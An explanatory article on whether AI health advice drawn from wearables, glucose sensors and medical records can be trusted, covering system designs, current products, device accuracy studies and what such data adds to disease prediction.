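# Can AI health recommendations built on intimate personal data be trusted?

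## How personal data becomes health advice

A health recommendation system is software that turns data about a person into advice on what they should do for their health or well-being. The advice may be one word on a watch face, a bedtime, a week's training plan or a suggestion to see a doctor. Newer systems use frequent, detailed records of a person's body and habits, such as minute-by-minute heart rate, nightly sleep, glucose, meals or location. Watches, rings and skin-worn glucose sensors produce much of this data, and several products now add laboratory results and medical records.

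People collected personal health data long before software could explain it to them. The Quantified Self movement, whose members tracked their own bodies in search of self-knowledge, emerged around 2007. In *The Narrative Machine* (Timmerman Report, 2026), David Shaywitz writes that its enthusiasts ended up with a lot of data and little insight. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made it possible for users to get explanations of their data. One runner in Shaywitz's essay used to get only a number from his device, a heart-rate variability of 60, which worried him more than it informed him. He now gives his workout and sleep data to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and gets an explanation of what the numbers mean for his training.

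OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health questions in July 2026, up from the 230 million OpenAI reported in January. Both figures include people who had not connected any data.

### From sensor to outcome

When someone wears a watch overnight, five steps lie between the sensor's signal and any improvement in the wearer's health, and any one of them can fail even if the others work.

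Green LEDs on the back of the watch shine into the skin. Blood absorbs some of the light, so the reflection dips with every pulse. Software times these dips to measure heart rate and heart-rate variability (HRV), which is how much the gap between heartbeats changes from one beat to the next. Higher HRV generally goes with better recovery. The watches that Apple (2026) announced in September measure heart rate every five seconds and HRV as often as every five minutes.

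HRV is a derived metric, a number the device computes from raw signals instead of measuring directly. One common formula squares the differences between successive gaps, averages the squares and takes the root:

HRV = √( average of (gapᵢ₊₁ − gapᵢ)² )

Gaps between heartbeats of 1,000, 1,040, 990 and 1,030 milliseconds give an HRV of about 44 milliseconds. If the sensor misses the beat between the second and third gaps, the record becomes 1,000, 2,030 and 1,030, and the same formula gives about 1,015. Software can filter out an error that large, but smaller ones from a loose strap or a moving arm are harder to catch.

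A sleep laboratory identifies sleep stages mainly from brain waves, recorded by electrodes on the scalp. A watch can't record these, so a model estimates the stages from movement and pulse. Android Authority's *Google Health Coach is officially here to replace generic fitness advice* (2026) reports that new models from Google raised the accuracy of its sleep stages by 15%. Such an update can change a wearer's recorded deep sleep even if they slept exactly as before.

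The software then makes an inference about the person. Apple's watch, for example, combines recent activity, vital signs and a sleep score into a readiness score from 0 to 10. The conclusion can be wrong even if every input is correct, because low heart rate variability can follow a hard workout, a few drinks or the first day of a cold. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (Xie, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes two errors that can occur at this step. A model built for wellness may treat normal variation as disease, and a model may base its interpretation on an outdated clinical marker.

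The score then becomes a recommendation. Apple attaches one of four phrases to it: Recover, Pace Yourself, Ready or Go For It. When this step goes wrong, the cause is often a fact that no sensor recorded. Xie and colleagues describe a hypothetical patient with type 2 diabetes whose chatbot reads the glucose sensor's data and suggests more long-acting insulin. The patient's specialist advises against the increase because of recent episodes of dangerously low blood sugar that were missing from the data.

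To benefit from health advice, a person has to understand it and act on it. A patient may mistake a correct explanation of HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over some months, for a personal target, without allowing for other illnesses or the risk of low blood sugar. A person may also not act on the advice at all. Shaywitz tried the WHOOP fitness band at least twice and gave up each time because neither its data nor its AI advice changed his behavior much.

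Last, the change in behaviour has to improve health. A runner who always follows a watch's advice to rest may be no fitter after a year than one who ignores it.

Small weaknesses accumulate along such a chain. If each of the five steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would work only 59% of the time. These figures are invented, as nobody has measured the whole chain this way. A watch can also misjudge a night badly and still give good advice, since an earlier bedtime would help many people whatever their data showed. Good advice is therefore weak evidence that the chain worked, and evidence about one step does not carry over to the next. For example, Apple ran a study of more than 1,000 people in which its watch had the highest heart-rate accuracy among leading wearables. That result supports the heart-rate reading but doesn't show whether "Recover" is the right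 advice for someone on a given morning.

### Four designs

Systems differ in how they get from data to advice. Four designs cover most of them, and a single product may combine several.

**A fixed scoring formula** applies the same arithmetic to everybody. A typical one compares each of the night's metrics with the wearer's own recent average, multiplies each difference by a weight, and adds up the results:

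score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here z is tonight's value minus the wearer's average, divided by the usual spread from night to night. For someone whose HRV averages 60 milliseconds with a spread of 10, a night at 45 gives z = −1.5. The wearer's data determines tonight's values and the baseline but doesn't change the weights. Anyone can check such a formula if the maker publishes it. From the outside, Apple's readiness score appears to work this way, and the watch displays the factors behind each score. But Apple developed the algorithm on data from its Heart and Movement Study, so the weights may well be based on other people's records.

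**A predictor trained on many people's records** learns its weights from cases in which developers know both the inputs x, such as heart rate, sleep and age, and the outcome y, such as a later diagnosis. A training procedure adjusts the weights of a function f until f(x) comes as close to y as it can, on average, across all those people. The finished function then uses a new user's data to produce a forecast.

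To turn a forecast into advice, such as a recommendation to go to bed earlier, the system needs a counterfactual projection, which is a forecast of what would happen to a person if they behaved differently. Records of people who already go to bed early may not be enough to produce one, because those people may also be healthier for other reasons, such as drinking less and keeping regular working hours.

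**A contextual bandit** is an algorithm that picks one of several actions for a person, observes the result and adjusts its later choices. Suppose an app can send a prompt to walk, a prompt to stretch, or nothing. At each decision, the algorithm uses the current circumstances (the hour, the steps so far, last night's sleep) to estimate how well each option would work. It usually picks the option with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks another at random because it can only learn how well a prompt works by sending it. It then counts, say, the person's steps over the next half hour and updates its estimate, so the person's own responses change the advice. Because the algorithm is designed to maximise steps in that half hour, the prompts it favours may not improve the person's health.

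**A language-model coach** is a chatbot built on a large language model that reads a person's health data and gives advice in conversation. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of one in unusual detail. The system, developed largely at Google, has three specialist programs and a coordinating program that assigns them tasks and merges their answers. If a user asks about last week's sleep and how to improve it, the data specialist plans an analysis, writes computer code to carry it out, runs the code and corrects it when it fails. A health specialist looks up medical sources and interprets the results alongside any blood tests. A coaching specialist asks about the user's goals and obstacles before it suggests anything.

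The data specialist uses code because language models are unreliable at working out trends from long columns of numbers. They also tend to answer even when the data can't support an answer. When experts' criteria for a sound analysis included checking that there was enough data, the underlying model alone met that criterion 5.3% of the time, and the data specialist met it 66.5% of the time. The underlying models came from the Gemini 2.0 family, which Google has since replaced, but Heydari and colleagues found that the data specialist's gains carried over to other leading models.

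### Data a model learns from and data it only reads

The phrase "trained on your data" confuses training a model with showing it data. Training changes a model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine how it responds to everyone. Showing a model data adds that data to the text it processes for one answer, without changing the parameters. Heydari and colleagues built their coach around an existing language model and showed it each person's records. They did not train a new model. The commercial chatbots work in much the same way. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, the company does not use connected medical records, Apple Health data, or conversations that draw on them to train its foundation models. Anthropic likewise does not train its models on users' health data.

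Two people with different hearts and habits consult the same model, and only the text it receives differs. Advising someone for a year does not by itself make the coach better at advising them. It can appear to improve because ChatGPT can store "memories" from conversations, such as a goal of sleeping better before early shifts, which can be reused later. These memories add to the text the model receives but do not change the model itself.

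Deleting synced data is much easier than removing one person's influence from a trained model. When a user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, although anything already quoted in a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation.

Personal data often goes missing before it reaches the model, so it cannot inform the advice. Readings from an Oura ring or a WHOOP band reach ChatGPT through Apple Health, and OpenAI warns that some of those companies' own scores may not transfer. ChatGPT draws on connected data when it appears relevant, so a user who has linked five years of records may still get an answer that uses none of them. OpenAI suggests typing "@Health" to make ChatGPT more likely to use connected data.

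### The products in late 2026

Google turned its Fitbit app into Google Health in May 2026. *A new era for your wellness* (Helgren, 2026) presents the Google Health Coach, built on Gemini, as part of a paid subscription. Some early users seem to have had trouble with it, judging by the errors described in TechRadar's *Google Health's mistakes are a grave warning*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, now called Health in ChatGPT, in January and opened a revised version to American users in July. Anthropic added health connections to Claude in January for American subscribers on its Pro and Max plans, as reported in MacRumors' *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health* (2026).

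The readiness score is a feature of the watches Apple announced in September, but the company has delayed its redesigned Health app, which is meant to add AI-written guidance. Apple added the app to test versions of its iPhone software but removed it in October (Hall, 2026, *iOS 27.2 beta 4 no longer includes Apple's overhauled Health app*). It restored the app in November (MacRumors, 2026, *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Back Apple's Redesigned Health App*). In late November, *5 iOS 27.3 changes coming to your Apple devices by 2027* (Espósito, 2026) still listed it among features to come.

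| Product | Data it takes | What the maker says it is not for |
|---|---|---|
| Google Health Coach | Activity, sleep and vital signs from Fitbit and Pixel devices; linked apps; medical records in the US | Medical purposes, including diagnosing, treating or monitoring disease |
| Health in ChatGPT | Apple Health; records from supported US hospital systems; the clinic chain One Medical; the blood-testing company Function Health | Diagnosis or treatment |
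| Claude's health connections | Medical records and laboratory results through HealthEx and Function; Apple Health; Android's Health Connect | Diagnosis, or replacing professional advice |
| Apple's watch and redesigned Health app | Watch, iPhone and AirPods data; clinical records; laboratory tests; other companies' apps and devices | Medical use (stated for the Vitals app) |

Oura and WHOOP entered this market earlier. Oura's ring and WHOOP's wristband record sleep, heart rate and heart rate variability, which the companies turn into their own scores. Apple's planned Health Age feature compares a person's metrics with their age in years, and Campbell (2026), in *Apple's redesigned Health app is available now*, saw it as bringing Apple's app into line with both rivals. The feature can use VO2 max, the most oxygen a person can use during hard exercise. Watches estimate this value, which laboratories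 can measure directly.

The disclaimers in the table matter for the products' legal status, but they fit poorly with the uses the same companies promote. For example, OpenAI says its product is not for diagnosis but invites users to ask what a laboratory result means.

### Trust and trustworthiness

An AI health system is trustworthy for a given use if its advice is right often enough for that use and for people like the user. Trust is the user's readiness to act on the advice without checking it. Either can exist without the other, so a careful person may ignore a sound warning, and a worried person may follow a bad suggestion because it is worded kindly and fluently.

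Conversation makes it easier to miss the gap between the data and the advice. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, point out that people without clinical training often cannot check what an AI health coach tells them, and that some take its empathy as a sign of professional accountability, which it lacks. In an example from Shaywitz's essay, an engineer in India gave Claude his calendar and heart-rate record and asked which colleague was causing him stress. Claude named a "prime suspect". A raised pulse during that colleague's meetings would fit this answer, but coffee, climbing stairs or the timing of the meetings could explain it equally well.

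Even careful researchers can confuse trust with trustworthiness. Heydari and colleagues asked 17 users to compare their AI health specialist with the plain Gemini model on questions that came with personal data. The users rated the specialist 96.9% for "trustworthiness" and the plain model 38.7%. On more than 2,000 professional examination questions, the specialist answered 83.6% correctly and the plain model 81.8%. The tasks differ, so the results are not exactly comparable, and the specialist also cited its sources, which helps readers check its answers. But the ratings measured how much the 17 users trusted each system, and they differed by 58 points while the examination scores differed by less than two.

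Anyone deciding whether to follow such a system's advice therefore needs to ask whether the advice is right, what evidence justifies relying on it, and whether it was based on the user's data, other people's data, or general knowledge that would have produced the same advice for anyone.

An AI coach's explanation of its advice does not establish what drove that advice. Liu and Liu warn that an explanation composed after the fact can sound plausible without reflecting how the output was produced. Such an explanation may lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation names the inputs that really changed the output.

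The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Xie and colleagues place sleep and fitness support at the low-risk end of a scale, and medication advice and interpreting symptoms towards the high-risk end. One conversation with the same coach can cover the whole range, from a late bedtime to a dose of insulin.

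## Accuracy studies: how good the input data is

Researchers validate a device by comparing its readings with those from a reference instrument used on the same people, at the same time or within a few days. For VO2 max and calories burned, the reference is usually indirect calorimetry, which measures the oxygen a person takes in and the carbon dioxide they breathe out. For heart rate, it is an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical signal. Sleep trackers are compared with polysomnography, an overnight recording made in a sleep laboratory, and glucose monitors with blood samples.

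### Measures of error

Mean bias is the average of the device's reading minus the reference, so readings that are too high cancel readings that are too low. Mean absolute percentage error ignores direction. It expresses the size of each error as a percentage of the reference value and averages those percentages. The limits of agreement describe how far individual readings stray:

limits = mean bias ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

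If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall between the two limits. Here are four invented people whose VO2 max a laboratory and a watch have both assessed, in millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute:

| Person | Laboratory | Watch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 35 | 41 | +6 |
| Ben | 40 | 34 | −6 |
| Cleo | 45 | 51 | +6 |
| Dev | 50 | 44 | −6 |

The watch's mean bias is zero, but its readings are wrong for all four people, and they put Ana above Ben, the reverse of the laboratory results. The mean absolute percentage error is 14.4%, and the limits of agreement are −13.6 and +13.6.

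A second watch that read 6 too low for everyone would have the same percentage error, but its wearers could correct it by adding 6. Wearers of the first watch can't correct their readings because they can't tell whether their own are too high or too low.

### VO2 max

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* reported that independent researchers had found Apple's VO2 max estimates were 13% too low on average. The column does not name the research, but the most likely source is Lambe, O'Grady and colleagues' *Investigating the accuracy of Apple Watch VO2 max measurements* (2025), which compared estimates from Apple Watches, mostly Series 9, with results from a maximal treadmill test. Among the 28 healthy adults in the analysis, the mean absolute percentage error was 13.31%.

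That figure is the average size of the errors in both directions. The average shortfall was 6.07 units against a laboratory mean of 49.35, or about 12%. The two percentages are close because most of the errors were underestimates. But the limits of agreement ran from 18.26 below the true value to 6.11 above it, so adding 13% to every reading would still leave many people with a badly wrong number.

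The Dublin group repeated the test on a newer watch and got almost the same result. *Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10* (Lambe, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) analysed 35 adults with a mean age of 23 and found a bias of −6.25, with limits of −18.23 and 5.73. The watch put 5 of the 35 in the right fitness band for their age and sex, and 18 at least two bands away. Errors of this size matter medically, because every 3.5 units of extra fitness goes with an 11% lower risk of death, according to a figure the study cites.

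Most of these volunteers were very fit, and the watch underestimated the fitter ones by more (7.79 units, compared with 2.41 for the rest). Its results could be quite different for an unfit or ill person. Neither study covers the watches Apple announced in September 2026.

Google's Pixel Watch 3 resembles the invented watch above. *The accuracy of VO2 max, heart rate and energy expenditure measurements* (2026) found a bias of −0.53, with limits of −12.56 and 11.50. These limits are about 24 units apart, the same as for the Apple Watch Series 10. Although Google's watch is much more accurate on average than Apple's, its readings are no better for distinguishing one wearer's fitness from another's.

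Apple's own validation was more favourable, with a bias of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4. *Assessing the Accuracy of Smartwatch-Based Estimation of Maximum Oxygen Uptake* (2024) quotes those figures, but its own test of the older Series 7 on 19 people found a bias of −4.51. Even Apple's standard deviation puts the limits of agreement nearly 9 units either side of the average error.

Much of the scatter comes from the method. An Apple Watch extrapolates from the rise in heart rate during ordinary outdoor walks, runs and hikes, without measuring the wearer at full effort. Heat, caffeine or a heavy bag can also raise the heart rate, which makes the wearer look less fit. Doctors' step tests and other sub-maximal tests extrapolate in a similar way, and Lambe and colleagues cite limits of about ±11 for those. The watch is therefore roughly as accurate as tests that clinics already use, and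 much less accurate than a laboratory test.

### Heart rate and its variability

Watches and rings are most accurate when they measure heart rate during sleep. *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability* (Dial, Hollander and colleagues, 2025) compared consumer devices with a chest-strap ECG that 13 healthy adults wore at home, for 536 nights in all. The average error in resting heart rate ranged from 1.0 beats per minute for the third-generation Oura ring to 1.8 for the WHOOP 4.0 band. These errors are smaller than a clinically meaningful change, which is about 5 to 7 beats per minute.

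Heart rate variability (HRV) was harder to measure accurately, with a mean absolute percentage error of 6% for the fourth-generation Oura ring, 8% for WHOOP, 11% for the Garmin Fenix 6 and 16% for the Polar Grit X Pro.

Two WHOOP employees, Grosicki and Presby (2025), object in *Accurate comparison of wearables requires contextual equivalence* that WHOOP weights its nightly figures towards the last period of deep sleep, while Dial and colleagues compared them with an average over the whole night. Heart rate and HRV differ between sleep stages, so some of WHOOP's apparent error may come from this difference in definition. That is a fair defence of the sensor, but it doesn't help a user or chatbot that compares WHOOP's HRV with Oura's as if both companies defined it the same way.

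A watch that measures heart rate accurately at night may not do so during exercise. In the Pixel Watch 3 study, at an average heart rate above 150 beats per minute, the limits of agreement ranged from 24 beats per minute too low to 20 too high.

### Sleep stages

In *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* (Schyvens, Peters and colleagues, 2025), 62 adults in Antwerp each wore two to four of the devices during one night of polysomnography. Fifty-two were men, and the sample included patients with suspected sleep apnoea. All six devices correctly identified more than 90% of the time participants spent asleep, but only 29% to 52% of the time they spent awake. Wakefulness is hard to detect from movement because someone lying still in bed moves about as little as someone sleeping.

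For the full set of stages, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, a score of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The scores ran from 0.21 for the Garmin Vivosmart 4 to 0.53 for the Apple Watch Series 8. The results for deep sleep, in minutes, show what this means for one night. (The sixth device, from Withings, merges deep sleep with dreaming sleep.)

| Device | Laboratory average | Device average | Limits of agreement | Recordings lost in whole or part |
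|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitbit Sense | 69 | 65 | −72 to 64 | 8 of 45 |
| Fitbit Charge 5 | 66 | 63 | −66 to 62 | 4 of 43 |
| WHOOP 4.0 | 61 | 92 | −30 to 93 | 5 of 45 |
| Garmin Vivosmart 4 | 76 | 120 | −199 to 288 | 18 of 43 |
| Apple Watch Series 8 | 71 | 46 | −86 to 36 | 15 of 35 |

The Fitbit Sense's estimate of deep sleep was off by only four minutes on average, but its error for one person could be as large as that person's total deep sleep. A comment such as "you got 20 minutes less deep sleep than usual" may therefore reflect only measurement error.

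Brand rankings also vary from test to test. The Apple Watch Series 8 came first in the Antwerp test. *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* (2025) summarises a 2023 comparison of 75 people in which the same model did worse than watches from Google, Samsung and Fitbit. Both tests predate Google's new 2026 sleep models.

### Calories burned

A watch has to infer energy expenditure from movement, pulse and facts such as body weight. *Advancement in wrist worn physical activity trackers*, a systematic review from August 2026, describes energy expenditure as the hardest quantity for wrist devices to get right. *Comparison of smartwatch-derived energy expenditure estimation during outdoor activities* (Cho, Campillo Rodriguez and Slade, 2026) cites errors of 25% to 70% in earlier studies.

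The Pixel Watch 3 did better, with a mean absolute percentage error of 15%. But its limits of agreement were −73 and +56 kilocalories during exercise that used 173 kilocalories on average. An app using these estimates to tell a user how much extra to eat after a workout could be wrong by a third or more.

### Glucose sensors and advice about single foods

A continuous glucose monitor uses a small probe under the skin to measure glucose in the fluid between cells, where levels lag behind those in the blood by some minutes. Several companies use these sensors to tell people without diabetes which foods suit them. For that advice to work, the sensor has to measure the glucose response to a meal correctly, and the response has to be similar when the person eats the same meal again.

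*Continuous glucose monitor overestimates glycemia* (Hutchins, Betts and colleagues, 2025) compared Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 2 with finger-prick blood tests in 15 healthy adults, who took seven fruit or sugar tests on separate days. The sensor read about 16 mg/dL too high and overstated the time above 140 mg/dL roughly fourfold. Whole fruit produced the smallest glucose rise of the seven by sensor, but the third smallest by finger-prick. A commercial smoothie had a glycaemic index (its effect on blood glucose relative to pure glucose) of 53 by finger-prick, which is low, and 69 by sensor, the top of the moderate range.

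The size of the overestimate varies between studies. *A Comparison of the Interstitial and Blood Glucose Responses* (2026) found an average bias of 1 mg/dL across 923 pairs of readings, but the limits of agreement were about 30 mg/dL either way. The sensor again read about 16 mg/dL too high when blood glucose was high.

Two glucose sensors worn by the same person can differ on which meals raise glucose most. In a 2020 study by Howard, Guo and Hall, 16 people wore an Abbott and a Dexcom sensor at the same time. The two sensors' meal rankings had a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.43, a measure based on how often both sensors put a pair of meals in the same order. That means they ranked more than a quarter of all possible pairs in opposite orders.

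Merino, Linenberg and colleagues (2022), several of whom worked for the personalised-nutrition company ZOE, found much better agreement between sensors than the 2020 study in *Validity of continuous glucose monitoring for categorizing glycemic responses to diet*. The correlation was 0.87 among 360 people wearing two Abbott sensors and 0.68 among 34 wearing one of each brand. The later study was larger, and its participants wore both brands on the upper arm, while those in the 2020 study wore them on different parts of the body. It also included muffins, milkshakes and bars that differed widely in carbohydrate, so they were easier to rank than mixed dinners. The disagreement is mostly between brands, and smaller than the 2020 result suggested.

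A person's glucose response to the same food or drink can vary from day to day even when two sensors worn at the same time agree closely. In the same ZOE data, two Abbott sensors on one person differed by about 4% for a standardised meal, but the same person's response to the same test drink on different days varied by about 30%.

*Imprecision nutrition?* (Hengist, Ong and colleagues, 2023) tested how repeatable people's glucose responses to ordinary meals are. Thirty adults without diabetes lived on a research ward of the US National Institutes of Health and ate from a repeating seven-day menu, which gave 1,056 pairs of responses to the same meal about a week apart. The researchers measured how far glucose rose above its starting level, averaged over two hours. With the Abbott sensor, the standard deviation of a person's responses was 10.7 mg/dL for the same meal and about 12 mg/dL for different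 meals, so knowing which meal someone had eaten hardly narrowed down their response.

Participants chose how much to eat and could snack between meals, which might explain some of this. But the result barely changed when the researchers kept only pairs of meals within 100 kilocalories of each other. The journal version (2025) has a milder title, which replaces the preprint's "unreliable" with "variability".

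An app that tests each food once will therefore rate some foods as bad because they were eaten on a bad day. On the ward, the third of meals with the lowest Abbott readings in week one were 93% below average that week and 48% below average in week two, so about half of their apparent advantage disappeared.

Suppose porridge raises someone's glucose by an average of 10 mg/dL more than eggs on toast, and the response to each breakfast varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 11 mg/dL. If the variation is random and follows a bell curve, a single test of each breakfast will rank them wrongly about one time in four. Averaging five tests of each cuts that to about one in 13. Nobody has established how many repeats real meals need, but Hengist and colleagues concluded that two are too few.

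*Interpreting Continuous Glucose Monitoring Through Metabolic Physiology* (2026) reports that average glucose after meals reproduces well, while the rise above baseline and the time to the peak vary more. But the average includes the person's usual glucose level, so it may reflect the person more than the food. A sensor user without diabetes has reason to take seriously a pattern across many meals, and to ignore a warning about a food based on eating it once.

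### Faults that look like changes in health

**A new device or new software** can suddenly change a user's readings. The Philadelphia Inquirer writer saw big swings in his resting heart rate each time he got a new Apple Watch, and ChatGPT treated them as a health signal. Apple told him that it keeps improving the measurement. Those improvements increase accuracy but make a ten-year chart less consistent. Changing brands can cause even larger jumps. Based on the Antwerp averages, someone who replaced an Apple Watch Series 8 with a WHOOP 4.0 would see their recorded deep sleep rise by nearly an hour. Upgrades don't always cause a jump, though. Dial and colleagues found the third and fourth generations of the Oura ring almost identical. Wearing the old and new devices together for a couple of weeks would show a user whether their readings differ.

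**Gaps in wear** distort averages when the missing days differ from the rest. If a person's HRV is 60 milliseconds on five nights of the week and 40 on the two nights when they drink, the true weekly average is 54. If they forget the watch on those two nights, the recorded average is 60, and a coach may wrongly conclude that they are recovering well. Data also goes missing when no one forgets the device. The Antwerp staff charged and synchronised every device themselves and still lost all or part of 15 of 35 Apple Watch recordings.

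**Less accurate readings in some groups** can make healthy people in those groups look less healthy than others. In the Series 10 study, the watch underestimated women's VO2 max by 8.55 units and men's by 3.82. More of the women were very fit, and the study had too few people to separate the effect of sex from that of fitness. Atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, also disturbs HRV, but the studies of healthy volunteers don't include people who have it.

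Skin tone is a plausible source of error because darker skin absorbs more of the green light that the sensors use. The recent validation studies were poorly suited to detecting this error. On the common scale from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest), the 2025 Apple Watch study included nobody darker than type III, and the 2026 study nobody darker than type IV. *Body fat, skin tone, and the accuracy of smartwatch caloric expenditure estimates* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026) still described the role of skin tone as insufficiently examined. These studies therefore don't show whether the accuracy figures above hold for people with dark skin.

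### When trends are more reliable than single values

Makers and many researchers reply that users should watch the trend on one device and pay less attention to the absolute value. The arithmetic supports them as long as the device's error b stays the same:

(true value in June + b) − (true value in May + b) = true change

A constant error, even a large one, cancels when one reading is subtracted from another, unless the device, its software or the way the person wears it has changed in between. Random error is larger in the difference between two single readings than in either reading alone, and only averaging over many days reduces it.

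Resting heart rate during sleep meets these conditions best. The typical error is one or two beats per minute, so a rise of six beats per minute that lasts a week, measured by the same ring, is very probably real, whatever its cause.

The accuracy of HRV data depends on the device. Dial and colleagues expressed each night's HRV as a distance from the wearer's own average, as many readiness scores do. On that measure, the third-generation Oura ring was off by 0.22 of the wearer's usual night-to-night spread, and the Garmin Fenix 6 by 0.51. An error of half the usual spread can make an ordinary night look poor. Grosicki and Presby add that stress can change how long a person spends in each sleep stage, so a device that gives one stage more weight may show a trend that a whole-night average would not.

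The case is weaker for sleep stages and VO2 max. Schyvens and colleagues suggest that the better watches could track large, lasting changes in sleep, but they recorded each person for only one night, so they could not test this. Lambe and colleagues knew of no independent study of whether Apple's VO2 max estimate is consistent over time. A steady rise in the estimate may mean that the wearer is getting fitter, or that they have started walking in cooler weather.

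Another difficulty is that users replace glucose sensors about every two weeks, so a trend over several months combines readings from many devices. Hutchins and colleagues subtracted each person's fasting error from the readings after a meal, but the corrected readings still overstated the time above 140 mg/dL about twofold. The error grew as glucose rose, so a constant correction could not remove it.

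## Cohort studies: what intimate data adds to prediction and what it can expose

Inaccurate readings can still help to predict disease. Random errors partly cancel when software averages readings from months of nights, and a watch's fitness estimates can be wrong for most people yet still provide some information about who is likely to fall ill. To measure how much such data helps, researchers running cohort studies collect it from a large group of people, record who has or later develops a disease, and check how well a model tells those people from the rest.

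Age, sex and body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight for height) already predict many diseases and take only a few seconds to type into a form. Sleep and heartbeat data improve a product's predictions only if it predicts disease more accurately with them than from those three facts alone.

### Scoring a prediction

Suppose a model estimates five people's risk of developing diabetes within ten years. The people and numbers are invented.

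| Person | Estimated risk | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Amir | 30% | Diabetes in year 2 |
| Beth | 12% | Diabetes in year 5 |
| Carl | 20% | No diabetes |
| Dina | 8% | No diabetes |
| Eli | 5% | No diabetes |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen person who developed the disease had a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen person who did not. The model ranks five of the six such pairs here correctly but wrongly puts Beth below Carl, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

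The C-index also accounts for timing. It is the share of pairs in which the person who fell ill first had the higher estimated risk, among all pairs where researchers know who fell ill first. Amir and Beth now count as a pair too, so the model ranks six of the seven pairs correctly, giving a C-index of 0.86. If Carl had left the study in year 3, nobody would know whether he fell ill before Beth. That pair would be excluded and the C-index would rise to 1, even though the model's estimates had not changed.

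Both scores measure only the ranking. A model that tripled every estimate would keep the same AUROC but give Amir a risk of 90%. Calibration measures how closely the estimated risks match actual rates of disease. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 people to whom it gives a 30% risk should develop the disease. An app that shows users a percentage needs good calibration as well as good ranking.

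Incremental value is how much a prediction improves when new data is added to simple facts:

incremental value = score(simple facts + new data) − score(simple facts)

An AUROC of 0.80 from a year of watch data means little if age alone would have scored 0.79.

Data leakage can make any of these scores too high. It happens when information from the test data reaches the model during training. Wearable recordings are prone to it because software usually cuts them into short, overlapping windows. If the software then assigns the windows to training and test sets at random, the model trains on near-copies of its test data. Chembakassery, Nair and Prassanna (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware federated temporal learning with explainable LLM-based coaching*, warn that many studies of activity recognition have inflated their accuracy in this way. Their own model, trained on earlier data and tested on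 later data, identified people's activities with 68% accuracy.

A similar error occurs when one person's records fall into both the training and test sets. A model trained on one week of a diabetic person's data may recognise that person in another week without having learned anything about diabetes. Researchers can prevent this by keeping all of a person's records in the same set.

Even a clean test on people from the same cohort may not show how well a model will work elsewhere. Finding out requires external validation, which means testing the model on data from people, places or devices that were not used to build it.

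### What models trained on sleep and wearable data predict

The largest recent studies use foundation models. Developers first train the model on a huge collection of recordings without diagnoses, so that it learns common patterns. They then adapt it to particular diseases using data from a smaller group of people whose diagnoses they know.

In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) trained a model called SleepFM on more than 585,000 hours of overnight recordings from about 65,000 people. The recordings came from sleep laboratories and included brain waves, heartbeat, muscle activity and breathing, which is much more than a watch can measure. They then tested the model on 5,019 other patients of Stanford's sleep clinic, using diagnoses that first appeared in their medical records more than a week after the recording. SleepFM predicted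 130 of 1,041 conditions with a C-index of at least 0.75.

Basic facts such as age and sex account for much of that performance. For death, SleepFM's C-index was 0.84, while a model given only age, sex, BMI and race or ethnicity reached 0.79. SleepFM's AUROC for prostate cancer was 0.90, but the model also receives each patient's age and sex, and sex alone is enough to rule out nearly all women. Across cancers as a group, the recordings raised the average AUROC only from 0.73 to 0.76.

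Thapa and colleagues also trained a model of the same design and size directly on the recordings, with age and sex, but without the first stage of training on tens of thousands of other people's nights. In every group of diseases, it scored within 0.02 of the model that used only the simple facts, so one night in a laboratory added almost nothing without that first stage.

In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues at Apple (2025) built a model from data that the company's watches and phones already produce. They used records from 161,855 people in the Apple Heart and Movement Study, some of whom had contributed for up to five years. The model takes a week of 27 hourly metrics, including steps, walking speed, resting heart rate and VO2 max. The researchers also combined this model with an earlier Apple model that uses the raw signal from the pulse sensor.

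| Study and outcome | What the baseline used | Baseline | With the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thapa and colleagues: death (C-index) | Age, sex, BMI, race or ethnicity | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Same study: circulatory diseases (average AUROC) | Same | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Same study: neurological diseases (average AUROC) | Same | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Erturk and colleagues: pregnancy (AUROC) | Age, sex, BMI and simple summaries of the watch data | 0.80 | 0.92 |
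| Same study: respiratory infection (AUROC) | Same | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Same study: diabetes (AUROC) | Same | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The Apple rows show the combined model. Its baseline already included the average and spread of each watch metric, so the gains come from a more sophisticated model and the pulse signal. They don't measure how much a watch adds to age, sex and BMI.

The gains were largest for conditions that come and go, such as pregnancy and infection, which change a person's body and routine within weeks. They were much smaller for long-standing conditions and medications. Without the pulse signal, the Apple model beat the baseline on 39 of 47 such outcomes, and the median gain on those 39 was 0.017, or fewer than two more pairs ranked correctly in every hundred. For diabetes, adding the behavioural data to the pulse signal did not improve the score.

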